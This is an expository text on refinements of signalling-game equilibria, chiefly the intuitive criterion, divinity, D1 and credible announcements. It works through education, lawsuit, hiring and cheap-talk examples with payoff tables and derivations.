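The teaching handout *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017) gives a shorter version of the test. An equilibrium fails if one type would gain from a deviation provided the receiver recognised that type, and no other type could gain from the same deviation whatever the receiver believed. With two types, the shorter version is equivalent to the full test except when there are ties. With more types, it can miss cases in which several types could gain and one of them is sure to gain.

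The full criterion is still used. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) applies it to a model in which one party offers another a contract, and adapts it to infinitely many types. A contract may then have probability zero even though some type offers it in equilibrium, so the paper restricts beliefs after every contract with probability zero, whether or not the contract is off the equilibrium path.

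### The speech

Cho and Kreps motivate the criterion with a speech that a deviating sender might make. In the quiche equilibrium, a surly sender who orders beer could tell the receiver that she should take him for surly, because he will be better off if she believes him. A wimp already gets to eat quiche without a fight, so he would be worse off ordering beer even if she believed he was surly.

A wimp could make the same speech, but he would also have to drink the beer, which would leave him worse off. The argument therefore depends on the payoffs, not on the speaker's honesty. Wolitzky describes the speeches as an informal motivation that the game leaves out, so the receiver has to work out the argument herself when she sees the beer.

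Park (2016), in *Plausibility of the Intuitive Criterion of Cho and Kreps*, writes a similar speech for a highly productive worker who has acquired an unexpected level of education. The worker tells the firm that no low-productivity worker would choose so much education, because he would end up with less than he gets in equilibrium. The firm should therefore conclude that the worker is highly productive.

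The speech assumes that the sender deviated on purpose. As Ray puts it, a type would never send an equilibrium-dominated message "except purely by error". Under the criterion, the receiver disregards such errors whenever some other type could have had a reason to send the message. Suppose that wimps sometimes picked up the wrong glass and surly types never did. A receiver who followed the criterion would still be certain, wrongly, that a beer-drinker was surly. A receiver who had seen such mistakes would have good reason to reject the criterion, but the standard model contains no information about them.

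### The education game

Spence's model of education shows more clearly what each kind of dominance can do. In Zeng's two-type version, a worker has productivity $t=1$ or $t=2$ and chooses an amount of education $m\ge0$, which costs him $m/t$. Education has no effect on productivity, but it costs the high type half as much as the low type. The employer sees $m$ and pays a wage equal to the worker's expected productivity, so the worker earns

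$$u_S=w(m)-\frac{m}{t},\qquad w(m)=1+\mu(t=2\mid m).$$

Noldeke and van Damme (1990) explain that Cho and Kreps obtained this wage by having two firms bid against each other for the worker. For now, we assume that the two types are equally common.

In a separating equilibrium the employer knows who the low type is and pays him 1. Education would cost him money without raising his wage, so he chooses $m=0$. The high type chooses some $m_H$ and gets a wage of 2. The low type must not want to copy him, which requires $2-m_H\le1$, or $m_H\ge1$. The high type must not prefer to skip education and accept a wage of 1, which requires $2-m_H/2\ge1$, or $m_H\le2$. Any $m_H$ from 1 to 2 satisfies both conditions, and it is part of an equilibrium if the employer pays 1 for any other amount of education.

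Plain dominance eliminates all but one of these equilibria. The low type can always get at least 1 without education. If he acquires more than one unit, he gets less than 1, even at a wage of 2. Every $m$ above 1 is therefore dominated for him, so the employer must attribute it to the high type and pay 2. A high type meant to choose $m_H=1.6$ can now switch to 1.1, keep the same wage and save 0.25. The same switch works for any $m_H$ above 1, so only $m_H=1$ remains.

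Economists call the result the Riley outcome, after John Riley, who singled it out in 1979. The low type chooses no education and gets 1. The high type chooses one unit, the least that keeps the low type from copying him, and gets $2-\tfrac12=1.5$.

In another equilibrium, both types choose zero education and receive a wage equal to the average productivity, 1.5. Neither type deviates because the employer would take anyone with education for a low type and pay him 1. Plain dominance does not rule out this equilibrium. It guarantees the high type a wage of 2 only if he acquires more than one unit of education, which would leave him with slightly less than the 1.5 he gets with none.

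The intuitive criterion rules out this equilibrium. If a low type chose $m=0.75$, even a wage of 2 would leave him with $2-0.75=1.25$, which is less than his equilibrium payoff of 1.5. A high type would get $2-0.375=1.625$ at that wage, which is more. The employer must therefore conclude that a worker who chooses $m=0.75$ is a high type and pay him 2, so the high type deviates.

The two tests give different results here because they use different benchmarks for the low type. In a separating equilibrium the low type earns 1, which is what he can guarantee himself, so both tests give the same result. In the pooling equilibrium he earns 1.5. Amounts of education between 0.5 and 1 could give him more than 1 but not more than 1.5, so they are equilibrium-dominated but not dominated. These amounts break the pooling equilibrium.

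Ray proves that with two types the criterion eliminates every equilibrium in which both types ever choose the same level of education. Suppose both sometimes choose $\hat m$ and receive a wage $w$, which must be below 2. The low type would be indifferent between this and a wage of 2 with $2-w$ more units of education. Slightly more education than that is equilibrium-dominated for him, so the employer must take anyone who acquires it for a high type. The extra education costs the high type only half as much, so he gains about $(2-w)/2$ by deviating.

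The Riley outcome survives. If a worker chooses less than one unit of education, either type could gain if paid a wage of 2, so the employer may suspect the low type and pay 1. Choosing more than one unit would leave both types worse off than in equilibrium, whatever the employer believed. The criterion therefore selects a single outcome in this game.

### How intuitive is the result?

The derivation of the Riley outcome did not use the proportion of low types. If that proportion is $p$, pooling on zero education pays everyone $2-p$, and Zeng shows that any education between $p$ and $2p$ breaks the pooling equilibrium. For example, if one worker in a hundred is a low type, pooling pays 1.99. A worker who acquires 0.015 units of education could get at most 1.985 if he is a low type but 1.9925 if he is a high type, so the employer must conclude that he is a high type, and the equilibrium fails.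 In the only outcome that survives, high types acquire a full unit of education and get 1.5 while low types get 1, so every worker is worse off than in the pooling equilibrium that the criterion rejected.

Whether plain dominance breaks the pooling equilibrium on zero education depends on the proportion of low types. Dominance guarantees the high type almost 1.5, so it breaks the equilibrium when low types are the majority, because the high type then gets less than 1.5 from pooling. If low types are a minority, the equilibrium survives.

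Kreps and Sobel call this influence of a few bad types perhaps the least appealing aspect of the theory. In their used-car example, 99% of the cars are good and 1% are lemons, yet the owners of good cars must still offer long warranties to distinguish themselves. They would not need the warranties if there were no lemons. To Kreps and Sobel, an equilibrium in which the harm done by lemons shrinks with their numbers seems more reasonable. They also report the criticism that the test treats the equilibrium payoffs as a status quo. Critics argue that an analyst who doubts an equilibrium cannot take its payoffs for granted. Streb accepts plain dominance but thinks the intuitive criterion goes too far for fully rational players, because it eliminates pooling in the education game even when neither type wants to separate.

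Cho and Kreps warned in 1987 that the intuitive criterion was "not completely intuitive." It does have some formal support. Kreps and Sobel report that in finite games, for all but exceptional payoffs, an equilibrium that fails the criterion also fails Kohlberg and Mertens's strategic stability, which requires a set of equilibria to survive every small perturbation of play. But according to a 2013 blog post, *Cho and Kreps*, the two economists also had "mixed feelings" about stability. In 2023, Kreps said that intuition is largely subjective and advised readers to judge for themselves which restrictions appealed to them.

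Their caution seems right. In the breakfast game, the criterion gives the answer that most people already favour. But in the education game with few low types, it selects an outcome that everyone would like to leave, because of a deviation that would gain the high type 0.0025 units of output.

### Messages that could tempt everyone or no one

The criterion restricts beliefs only when a message could tempt some types but not others. In the earlier pooling equilibrium on zero education, the two types are equally common and both earn 1.5. The table shows the most each type could get from each of three unexpected amounts of education.

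| Education | Low type, at best | High type, at best | Who could gain | What the employer may believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.85 | both | anything |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.625 | high type only | certainly a high type |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | neither | anything |

At 0.3, both types could be hoping for a high wage, so the employer may take the worker for a low type and pay him 1, which deters both. At 1.2, neither type could gain by deviating. Ray explains that the employer must then regard the deviation as an error, and the criterion doesn't restrict beliefs about which type makes errors. This freedom doesn't affect the equilibrium here, because neither type would choose 1.2 whatever the employer believed. The freedom at 0.3 would let the equilibrium survive if there were no amounts like 0.75 to break it. *The Intuitive and Divinity Criterion* (Munoz-Garcia and Espinola-Arredondo,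 2011) presents economic settings in which the criterion rules out none of the equilibria.

Excluding types that could only lose can never eliminate an equilibrium when messages do not directly affect payoffs, as Kreps and Sobel point out. The receiver can respond to an unexpected message exactly as she responds to some message that types send in equilibrium. Those types would then get their equilibrium payoffs, so she cannot exclude them. She can justify the response by believing that the unexpected message came from them, and no type gains by sending it.

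Even when education is costly, adding a third type makes the criterion much weaker. Wolitzky explains that the low type can be excluded only if the deviation would be unattractive to him even if the employer took him for the highest type. But a medium type who makes the same deviation can be sure only of being taken for a medium type.

Suppose that a third type of worker has productivity 3, and that the types with productivity 1 and 2 are equally common. In one equilibrium, the low and medium types both choose zero education and get a wage of 1.5. The high type chooses three units, just enough to keep the medium type from copying him, and gets $3-1=2$. The medium type would like to distinguish himself from the low type. But the low type could hope for a wage of 3, which would leave him with $3-1.5=1.5$ after 1.5 units of education, the same as he gets in equilibrium. The employer can therefore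 rule him out only when a worker chooses more than 1.5 units.

If the medium type acquires 1.6 units, the employer knows that he is not a low type. But she may still believe that he is a medium type and pay him 2, which leaves him with $2-0.8=1.2$, less than he gets in equilibrium. The high type would not choose 1.6 units either, since at a wage of 2 he would get about 1.47. If a worker acquired fewer than 1.5 units, the employer could still suspect a low type, and no type could gain by acquiring more than three. The low and medium types therefore continue to pool, and the equilibrium satisfies the intuitive criterion. Eliminating it takes a stronger test such as D1, which compares how readily each type would deviate.

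## Should the receiver suspect the type with more to gain?

The intuitive criterion rules out only types that could not gain from an unexpected message. Often two types could gain, but one would gain from almost any response and the other only from a very favourable one. Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, proposed that in such cases the message should not increase the probability the receiver gives the second type relative to the first. They called the equilibria that pass this test divine. Under stricter tests, of which D1 is the best known, she rules out the second type altogether.

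### A low settlement offer

*Signaling Games* (Banks, 1986), a doctoral thesis whose first chapter is joint work with Sobel, illustrates the idea with a lawsuit. The defendant knows whether he was negligent or careful, and the plaintiff thinks the two are equally likely. He offers her 3 or 5 to settle. If she refuses, they go to court, which discovers the truth. If he was negligent, he loses 11 and she gets 5, and if he was careful, he loses 6 and she gets nothing.

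In one equilibrium, both types offer 5, and the plaintiff accepts 5 but would refuse 3. If she refuses 3, her expected payoff is 5 times the probability that the defendant was negligent, so she must believe that probability is at least 3/5. The intuitive criterion allows this belief because either type would save 2 if she accepted 3.

The low offer is riskier for a negligent defendant, however. If the plaintiff accepts it with probability $q$, a careful defendant expects to lose $6-3q$ and a negligent one $11-8q$. Each loses 5 in equilibrium, so the careful defendant gains from the low offer if $q$ is above 1/3, and the negligent one only if $q$ is above 3/4. A careful defendant would therefore gain at any acceptance rate at which a negligent one would. Banks concludes that the low offer should not make negligence seem more likely than before. The plaintiff then puts the probability of negligence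 at 1/2 or less and accepts the 3, so the equilibrium fails.

Both defendants would gain the same amount if she accepted. The careful one has less to fear from a trial, so he gains in more cases. The tests in this family are based on how many cases each type gains in, rather than how much he gains.

### From a ranking to certainty

To state the tests exactly, let $MBR(m,T)$ be the set of responses to $m$, including randomised ones, that are best for the receiver under some belief. For each type $t$, define

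$$D(t,m)=\{r\in MBR(m,T):u_S(t,m,r)>u^*(t)\},$$

$$D^0(t,m)=\{r\in MBR(m,T):u_S(t,m,r)=u^*(t)\}.$$

The first set contains the responses that would make type $t$ strictly better off than in equilibrium, and the second those that would leave it indifferent. In the lawsuit, every $q$ from 0 to 1 is a possible best response, because the plaintiff is indifferent between her actions when she believes the probability of negligence is exactly 3/5. For the careful defendant, $D$ contains every $q$ above 1/3, and for the negligent one, every $q$ above 3/4.

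Suppose that every response that type $t$ would at least tolerate makes another type $t'$ strictly better off, so that

$$D(t,m)\cup D^0(t,m)\subseteq D(t',m).$$

Divinity then requires the odds of $t'$ against $t$ to be at least what they were under the prior:

$$\frac{\mu(t'\mid m)}{\mu(t\mid m)}\ \ge\ \frac{p(t')}{p(t)}.$$

Banks and Sobel derive this ranking by taking one response $r$ and supposing that every type expects it. Types that would gain send $m$, types that would lose do not, and indifferent types may do either. Bayes' rule then gives a belief. Doing this for every $r$ gives a set of beliefs, and the receiver may hold any of them or any average of them. Types that no response could tempt get probability zero, as under the intuitive criterion. The sender can then disregard responses that no permitted belief would justify. This may shrink the set of beliefs again, so the process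 repeats until nothing changes.

The result depends on the prior. If only 30% of defendants are careful, the plaintiff may still believe after a low offer that the probability of negligence is 70%. She then refuses the offer, so the equilibrium in which everyone offers 5 is divine. To remove this dependence, Banks and Sobel also defined universal divinity, which requires a belief that would be permitted under every prior. Since under one possible prior almost every defendant is careful, the plaintiff must be certain that a low offer comes from a careful defendant. The equilibrium therefore fails whatever the share of negligent defendants.

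If the inclusion above holds, D1 leads to the same certainty in one step, because the receiver must put zero probability on $t$. The remaining tests also rule out types, but under weaker conditions.

| Test | Condition on type $t$ | What the receiver may believe |
|---|---|---|
| Divinity | $D(t,m)\cup D^0(t,m)\subseteq D(t',m)$ for some $t'$ | The odds of $t'$ against $t$ are no lower than before |
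| D1 | The same | The sender is certainly not $t$ |
| D2 | $D(t,m)\cup D^0(t,m)\subseteq\bigcup_{t'\ne t}D(t',m)$ | The sender is certainly not $t$ |
| Universal divinity | D2, repeated with the types and responses that remain | The sender is none of the types removed in any round |
| Never a weak best response (NWBR) | $D^0(t,m)\subseteq\bigcup_{t'\ne t}D(t',m)$ | The sender is certainly not $t$ |

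If no type could gain from the message, none of these tests restricts the receiver's belief. The table gives divinity as a comparison of two types, but Banks and Sobel's full construction can be somewhat stricter because it also depends on which combinations of types would respond to each $r$.

Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, use "universal divinity" for the single step labelled D2 in the table. *The never-a-weak-best-response test in infinite signaling games* confirms that an equilibrium that passes NWBR also passes universal divinity and the intuitive criterion.

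Wolitzky points out a second way in which D1 is stricter than the intuitive criterion. D1 requires a single response to deter every type that considers deviating, whereas the intuitive criterion lets each type fear the response that is worst for itself, which may differ between types.

### When several types share the temptation

D2 differs from D1 when some other type is always more willing to deviate than $t$, but which type that is depends on the receiver's response. Wolitzky has an example in which a firm knows its quality and decides whether to hire a worker, who then decides how hard to work. A firm that does not hire gets 0. Each cell gives the firm's payoff from hiring, then the worker's.

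| Firm's quality | Worker tries hard | Makes a moderate effort | Slacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16, 2 | 1, 0 | −2, −1 |
| Medium | 8, 0 | 6, 1 | −4, 0 |
| Low | 4, −1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, no firm hires the worker, because she would assume that any firm that hired her was low-quality, and she would slack. Suppose she would make a moderate effort half the time and slack otherwise. A low-quality firm would then be indifferent about hiring her, a medium-quality one would gain 1 and a high-quality one would lose 0.5. If she would try hard a fifth of the time and slack otherwise, the low-quality firm would again be indifferent, but the high-quality firm would gain 1.6 and the medium-quality one would lose 1.6. Neither of the better firms gains in both cases, so D1 does not exclude the low-quality firm, and the equilibrium passes.

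But any response that a low-quality firm would tolerate makes at least one of the other two gain. This is already enough for D2 to exclude the low-quality firm, though Wolitzky uses the example to separate D1 from NWBR. The worker then believes that the firm is of high or medium quality, so she never slacks. Every firm would gain by hiring her, and the equilibrium fails.

NWBR goes further still by looking only at responses that leave $t$ exactly indifferent, and this can give strange results. In an example from Banks's thesis, two types send the same message and get 0. Another message would bring one of four responses, with these payoffs:

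| Type | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1, 3 | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | 1, −2 |
| Second | 1, −2 | 1, 0 | −2, 2 | −1, 3 |

The only best response that leaves the second type indifferent is to play $a_2$ with probability 2/3 and $a_3$ otherwise. The first type would gain 1/3 from that response, so NWBR excludes the second type. The receiver, now certain that she faces the first type, plays $a_1$. The first type would then lose 1 by deviating, and the second type would gain 1. The equilibrium fails because the second type wants to deviate, even though the receiver has ruled that type out.

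Cho and Sobel call this feature of NWBR "particularly unattractive" and note that D1 and universal divinity do not share it. They also show that the feature disappears in monotonic games, where all types rank the receiver's best responses in the same order. Each type then gains from any response above some threshold, so the sets $D(t,m)$ are nested, and D1, universal divinity and NWBR all select the same equilibria.

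The types must rank randomised responses in the same order, as well as pure ones. The three firms all prefer hard work to moderate effort and moderate effort to slacking, but they rank mixtures of these differently, which is why D1 and NWBR can differ in this example.

### Three types of worker

The education game with three types shows what D1 adds to the intuitive criterion. Zeng gives the types productivities of 1, 2 and 3 and prior probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. As before, the cost of $m$ units of education to type $t$ is $m/t$, and the employer pays a wage equal to the productivity she expects.

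In one equilibrium, the low and medium types choose no education and get their average productivity,

$$\frac{0.35\times1+0.20\times2}{0.55}\approx1.36.$$

The high type chooses 3.27 units, the least that keeps the medium type from copying him, and gets $3-3.27/3\approx1.91$. The employer pays 1 for any other amount.

This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, like the similar one in the previous section. The employer may still pay 1 for anything below 1.64 units and 2 for amounts from 1.64 to 3.27, and neither wage would tempt anyone to deviate.

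For D1, the useful figure is the lowest wage at which each type would be willing to choose $m$:

$$w_L=1.36+m,\qquad w_M=1.36+\frac m2,\qquad w_H=1.91+\frac m3.$$

$D(t,m)$ contains the wages above type $t$'s threshold, up to the maximum of 3, so the type with the lowest threshold has the largest set. The medium type's threshold is below the low type's for any positive $m$, because education costs him less. It is below the high type's for any $m$ under 3.27, because the high type already earns so much more that he would need a higher wage to switch to a small amount of education. Under D1, the employer is therefore certain that any deviation between 0 and 3.27 comes from a medium type, and she pays 2.

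| Education | Low type needs | Medium type needs | High type needs | Medium type's gain at a wage of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.61 | 2.08 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 2.36 | 1.86 | 2.24 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 2.11 | 2.41 | −0.11 |
| 2.5 | more than 3 | 2.61 | 2.74 | −0.61 |

At a wage of 2, the medium type gains from any education below 1.27 units, so the equilibrium fails D1. He can now distinguish himself by choosing an amount that the low type would want at a smaller range of wages than he would, even if the low type would want it at some wages.

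The equilibrium that passes is the Riley outcome, in which the types separate with as little education as possible. The low type chooses no education, the medium type one unit and the high type three, and their payoffs are 1, 1.5 and 2.

### When D1 leaves a single outcome

Cho and Sobel prove that this result holds more generally. They assume a finite number of types, messages that can take any value from zero to some maximum, and a response, such as a wage, that can take any value in an interval. Every type prefers a higher response. The receiver has one best response to each belief, and it rises when she thinks better of the sender. Payoffs also have the single-crossing property, which means that if a lower type is willing to send a larger message in return for a higher response, every higher type strictly prefers to do so. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions on the shape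 of payoffs, exactly one equilibrium outcome passes D1.

The main step of the proof shows why types cannot share a message below the maximum. Suppose some types do share such a message, and let $t'$ be the highest type that sends it. By single crossing, any response that would make a lower type willing to switch to a slightly larger message would make $t'$ strictly better off switching. D1 therefore rules out every type below $t'$ as the sender of the larger message, so the receiver responds to it at least as favourably as she would to $t'$ alone. This response is clearly better for $t'$ than her response to the mixed group, and sending the larger message reduces the payoff of $t'$ only slightly, so $t'$ deviates.

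Types may share the maximum message, because there is no larger one to send. In an example of Cho and Sobel's, workers can acquire two kinds of education, each limited to one unit. Suppose that three equally common types have productivities of 1, 2 and 9, and that the least productive type bears a total cost of 2 if he acquires one unit of each kind. All three types acquire the full amount and receive a wage of 4, their average productivity. Even the least productive type prefers this, because he gets 2 after the cost of education, compared with 1 if he reveals himself. If the maximum is high enough, however, all types separate, and the result is the Riley outcome.

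The proof needs both intervals, because one makes a small step available and the other makes the receiver respond to it. Cho and Sobel illustrate this with an example that has only two possible messages, and the two-type education game can illustrate it too. In this version, productivities of 1 and 2 are equally common and a worker can choose only 0 or 1.2 units of education. In one equilibrium, nobody acquires education and everyone gets 1.5. The high type would get only 1.4 from choosing 1.2 units, even if the employer were certain he was the high type. Neither type could gain by deviating, so D1 doesn't restrict the employer's beliefs and the equilibrium passes the test.

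The separating equilibrium, in which the high type gets 1.4 and the low type gets 1, also passes. So does a third equilibrium, in which the high type chooses 1.2 units of education with probability one third and the wage for no education is 1.4.

Restricting the responses can leave even more equilibria. Let education vary freely again, but suppose that the employer can pay only 1 or 2 and prefers to pay 2 when she thinks the worker is at least 50% likely to be a high type. If 60% of all workers are high types, both types can choose the same amount of education, anywhere from 0 to 1, and earn a wage of 2. The high type already gets the top wage, so he has no reason to distinguish himself. If a worker gets less education than that amount, the employer concludes that he is a low type, as D1 requires, and pays him 1. Cho and Sobel find a similar continuum in their version.

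Their result also needs single crossing. In models where a monopolist chooses its output to deter a rival from entering, this condition can fail at high outputs. Cho and Sobel report that the only equilibrium to pass D1 may then be a pooling one that every type of monopolist prefers to any separating equilibrium.

Where the theorem holds, D1 is as sensitive to rare types as the intuitive criterion is with two types, and the effect spreads to higher types. If workers have productivity 2 or 3, their payoffs are 2 and 2.33. If a few workers with productivity 1 are added, both other types must acquire one more unit of education, and their payoffs fall to 1.5 and 2. Cho and Sobel acknowledge this sensitivity and warn that a modeller should not be confident in such predictions if the true game may differ slightly from the model.

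### Willing more often, or certainly the one?

The step from divinity to D1 is large. If $D(t,m)$ lies inside $D(t',m)$, more responses would tempt $t'$ than would tempt $t$. But the sender deviates because of the responses he expects, and we can't infer those from the inclusion.

Suppose that the response a sender expects varies from person to person, with a distribution $F$ that is the same for every type, and that he sends $m$ if the response he expects would make him better off. Bayes' rule then gives

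$$\frac{\mu(t'\mid m)}{\mu(t\mid m)}=\frac{p(t')}{p(t)}\cdot\frac{F(D(t',m))}{F(D(t,m))}.$$

If $D(t,m)$ lies inside $D(t',m)$, the last fraction is at least 1, as divinity requires. D1 requires the ratio to be infinite, which happens only if no sender ever expects a response good enough to tempt $t$, and the payoffs don't guarantee that.

Suppose that workers' expectations of the wage for one unit of education in the three-type game are spread evenly from 1 to 3. A medium type would then deviate to one unit with probability 0.57, a high type with probability 0.38 and a low type with probability 0.32. After allowing for how common each type is, an employer who sees this deviation should believe that she faces a medium type with probability 0.29, a high type with probability 0.43 and a low type with probability 0.28. Under D1, she would be certain that the worker is a medium type, even though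 a high type is more likely.

The formula also assumes that a sender's expectations do not depend on his type. Battigalli and Catonini call this the independence hypothesis and note that it is the informal justification for divinity. If careful defendants expected plaintiffs to refuse low offers and negligent ones expected them to accept, low offers would come from the negligent. The ranking would then be the wrong way round, although the sets of tempting responses would not change.

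Banks concedes that an expectation shared by all types "may seem odd", because there is only one sender and his type may affect what he expects. The assumption is easier to accept if the types have had the same opportunities to learn how receivers behave. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) derives restrictions close to divinity from such a model.

### How far the weaker ranking goes

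Banks defends divinity as "a minimal restriction" on beliefs and doubts that the stricter requirements of strategic stability are plausible. In the three-type game, the minimal restriction is enough. At one unit of education, the medium type needs a wage of 1.86, the high type 2.24 and the low type 2.36. Divinity therefore requires that the odds of medium against high, and of high against low, be no lower than under the prior. Every belief that satisfies this is an average of three:

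- The worker is certainly of medium type, which gives a wage of 2.
- He is of medium or high type in the original proportions, which gives 2.69.
- He may be any type, as under the prior, which gives 2.10.

The wage is therefore at least 2 under any permitted belief, and the medium type gains. With the evenly spread expectations above, for example, the employer pays 2.15. D1 correctly rejects the equilibrium in this game, although the belief it gives is implausible. A modeller who accepts only the ranking can also reject the equilibrium.

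In the lawsuit with 30% careful defendants, by contrast, the plaintiff accepts a low offer only if she believes that at least 40% of low offers come from careful defendants. If defendants' expectations of $q$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, careful defendants make the low offer with probability 2/3 and negligent ones with probability 1/4. Then 53% of low offers come from careful defendants, so she accepts and the equilibrium fails. But if every defendant expects her to accept with probability at least 4/5, both types make the low offer. The proportion of careful defendants stays at 30%, and she is right to refuse. Divinity leaves open whether she should accept, which seems reasonable because the answer depends on defendants' expectations, which the model does not specify. D1 rejects the equilibrium in both cases.

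Even so, divinity is sometimes a strong restriction. If all three types of worker chose no education, each would get the average wage of 2.10, more than any of them gets in the Riley outcome. Now suppose a worker acquires one unit of education. A low type could get at most 2 by doing so, so the employer rules him out. The high type gains whenever the medium type does, so the employer must put the odds of high against medium at 0.45 to 0.20 or more, and the wage is at least 2.69. The high type would then get at least 2.36 after the cost of education, so he deviates. Readers who dislike the intuitive criterion because it eliminates a pooling equilibrium that suits everyone will have the same objection to divinity.

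In *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, Eső and Schummer (2009) reach the Riley outcome in monotonic games without comparing how often types would gain. They look for deviations that only one group of types could profit from, whatever the receiver believes about the members of that group.

As Banks notes, these stricter tests are no more use than the intuitive criterion when messages do not directly affect payoffs: every equilibrium survives.

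## Can a deviation work as a credible announcement?

The tests so far cover each type's own reasons for sending an unexpected message, but not whether several types would send it together. This matters because the receiver's response depends on all the types she thinks might have sent it. Several economists have therefore treated an off-path message as an announcement, "my type is in the set $K$", which the receiver should believe if exactly the types in $K$ would want to make it when she believes it. The surly beer-drinker's speech is the simplest case, since he is the only member of $K$.

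### Perfect sequential equilibrium

Grossman and Perry (1986), in *Perfect sequential equilibrium*, turn this idea into a condition on beliefs. They give each player a "metastrategy", a plan with an action for every belief the player might hold. The analyst can then work out how play would continue if the receiver interpreted an unexpected move differently.

In a signalling game, suppose that the receiver sees an off-path message $m$, rules out every type outside $K$ and keeps the prior odds among the rest:

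$$p_K(t)=\frac{p(t)}{\sum_{t'\in K}p(t')}\quad\text{for } t\in K.$$

Let $r_K$ be her best response to this belief, and assume for simplicity that she has only one. The announcement is credible if

$$K=\{t\in T:\ u_S(t,m,r_K)>u^*(t)\}.$$

Every type in $K$ must gain from the response, and no other type may gain from it. If such a set exists, the receiver must hold the corresponding belief, the types in $K$ deviate, and the equilibrium fails. A perfect sequential equilibrium is one that no credible announcement upsets. The full definition also covers indifferent types, which may or may not send the message, so the receiver can give them less than their full weight.

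In the quiche equilibrium, the set containing only the surly type passes this test for beer, because he gains from switching to beer if the receiver then spares him, and a wimp would not. The beer equilibrium survives. If the receiver believes that a quiche-eater is a wimp, she duels him, and he does worse than if he had drunk beer. If she holds any belief that leads her to spare him, only a wimp gains from eating quiche, so neither "I am surly" nor "I could be either" is credible.

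### When two types gain together

In an example from Eső and Schummer, the announcement can cover both types. An employee is equally likely to be quantitative or not, and he knows which. He can take an MBA, after which his employer promotes him to head of human resources or chief financial officer (CFO), or keeps him as an assistant with a raise. Each cell gives the employee's payoff, then the employer's.

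| Employee | No MBA | MBA, then head of HR | MBA, then CFO | MBA, then a raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Not quantitative | 2, 2 | 1, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

In one equilibrium nobody takes the MBA, because the employer would assume that a graduate is not quantitative and put him in charge of HR. If both types took the degree, the employer would give everyone a raise, and all three payoffs would increase from 2 to 3.

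The intuitive criterion keeps the bad equilibrium because both types could gain from the MBA. D1 keeps it too. If the employer chose HR with probability 0.4 and a raise otherwise, only the non-quantitative employee would gain from the MBA, and if she chose CFO, only the quantitative one would. Since each type would gain in a case where the other would not, D1 excludes neither.

Grossman and Perry's test removes the equilibrium. If the employer reads the MBA as "I could be either type", she keeps her prior of 1/2 and offers a raise, and both types gain. But the announcement "I am quantitative" is also credible, because it brings promotion to CFO, which only the quantitative employee wants. Eső and Schummer think this makes the joint announcement suspect. An employee who could identify himself and get a payoff of 5 has less reason to make the joint announcement and get 3, so the employer should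 not assume that the two types make it in their original proportions.

A small change to the payoffs avoids this complication. Suppose a quantitative employee gets only 1 as CFO. Neither type now wants the employer to identify him, and "I could be either type" is the only credible announcement. The intuitive criterion and D1 still keep the equilibrium without MBAs, and Grossman and Perry's test still removes it. The case for removing it is good here, since the employer doesn't need to keep her prior exactly. She offers a raise whenever she thinks the probability that a graduate is quantitative is between 0.4 and 0.6.

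### Messages that cost nothing

Announcements are most useful in "cheap talk" games, where messages do not directly affect anyone's payoff and the other tests rule nothing out. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, explain that one can remove the unexpected messages in such games. The types that send a given message in equilibrium can instead choose at random between it and all the unused ones. The receiver learns the same thing from each of these messages and responds to each in the same way, so the sender is willing to randomise. The outcome is unchanged, but there are no off-path beliefs left to restrict.

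Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, avoids this problem by assuming that the players already share a language. The receiver then understands an unexpected statement, which he calls a neologism, from the ordinary meaning of its words and only has to decide whether to believe it. Farrell also assumes that for every set $K$ of types, the sender has an unused message that means "my type is in $K$". The condition for believing it is the same as Grossman and Perry's, and an equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

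Lai and Lim designed two games that show how the test selects between equilibria. The sender has two equally likely types, and the receiver chooses either a neutral action or an action suited to one of the types.

| Game and sender's type | Neutral action | Action for first type | Action for second type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, first type | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 1, second type | 30, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |
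| Game 2, first type | 50, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 2, second type | 10, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |

Both games have an equilibrium in which the sender reveals his type, and another in which he reveals nothing and the receiver takes the neutral action. In Game 1, the revealing equilibrium gives each type a payoff of 20. If the sender said "I could be either type", the receiver would take the neutral action and each type would get 30, so the neologism is credible and the revealing equilibrium fails. The uninformative equilibrium survives because neither type wants to identify himself.

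In Game 2 the result is reversed. In the revealing equilibrium, only the first type would want to say "I could be either type", because the second type's payoff would fall from 20 to 10. The receiver therefore need not believe it. In the uninformative equilibrium, the second type gets 10 and could get 20 by identifying himself, while the first type's payoff would fall from 50 to 0 if he made the same claim. The second type's claim is credible, so only the revealing equilibrium is neologism-proof.

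### When every equilibrium fails

In some games, such as the two-type education game when low types are a minority, credible announcements eliminate every equilibrium. The intuitive criterion leaves only the Riley outcome, in which low types earn 1 and high types earn 1.5. It rejects the other equilibria because high types can identify themselves with some unexpected amount of education. An announcement by one type leaves the receiver only one possible belief, so Grossman and Perry's test also rejects those equilibria.

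But it may reject the Riley outcome too. Suppose that one worker in a hundred is a low type, and that a worker acquires 0.1 units of education to announce that he could be either type. An employer who believes him pays 1.99. A low type then gets 1.89 after the cost of education and a high type gets 1.94, so both gain and the announcement is credible. In general, if the proportion of low types is $p$, the high type gains from the joint announcement when

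$$2-p-\frac m2>1.5,\qquad\text{that is, when } m<1-2p,$$

and the low type gains at any such $m$ too. No equilibrium survives when $p$ is below 1/2. When $p$ is 1/2 or more, the Riley outcome survives.

This result partly answers the complaint that a few bad types should not force everyone else into costly signalling. Grossman and Perry's test rejects the outcome that leaves everyone worse off, but it also rejects pooling, so it cannot predict what workers will do instead.

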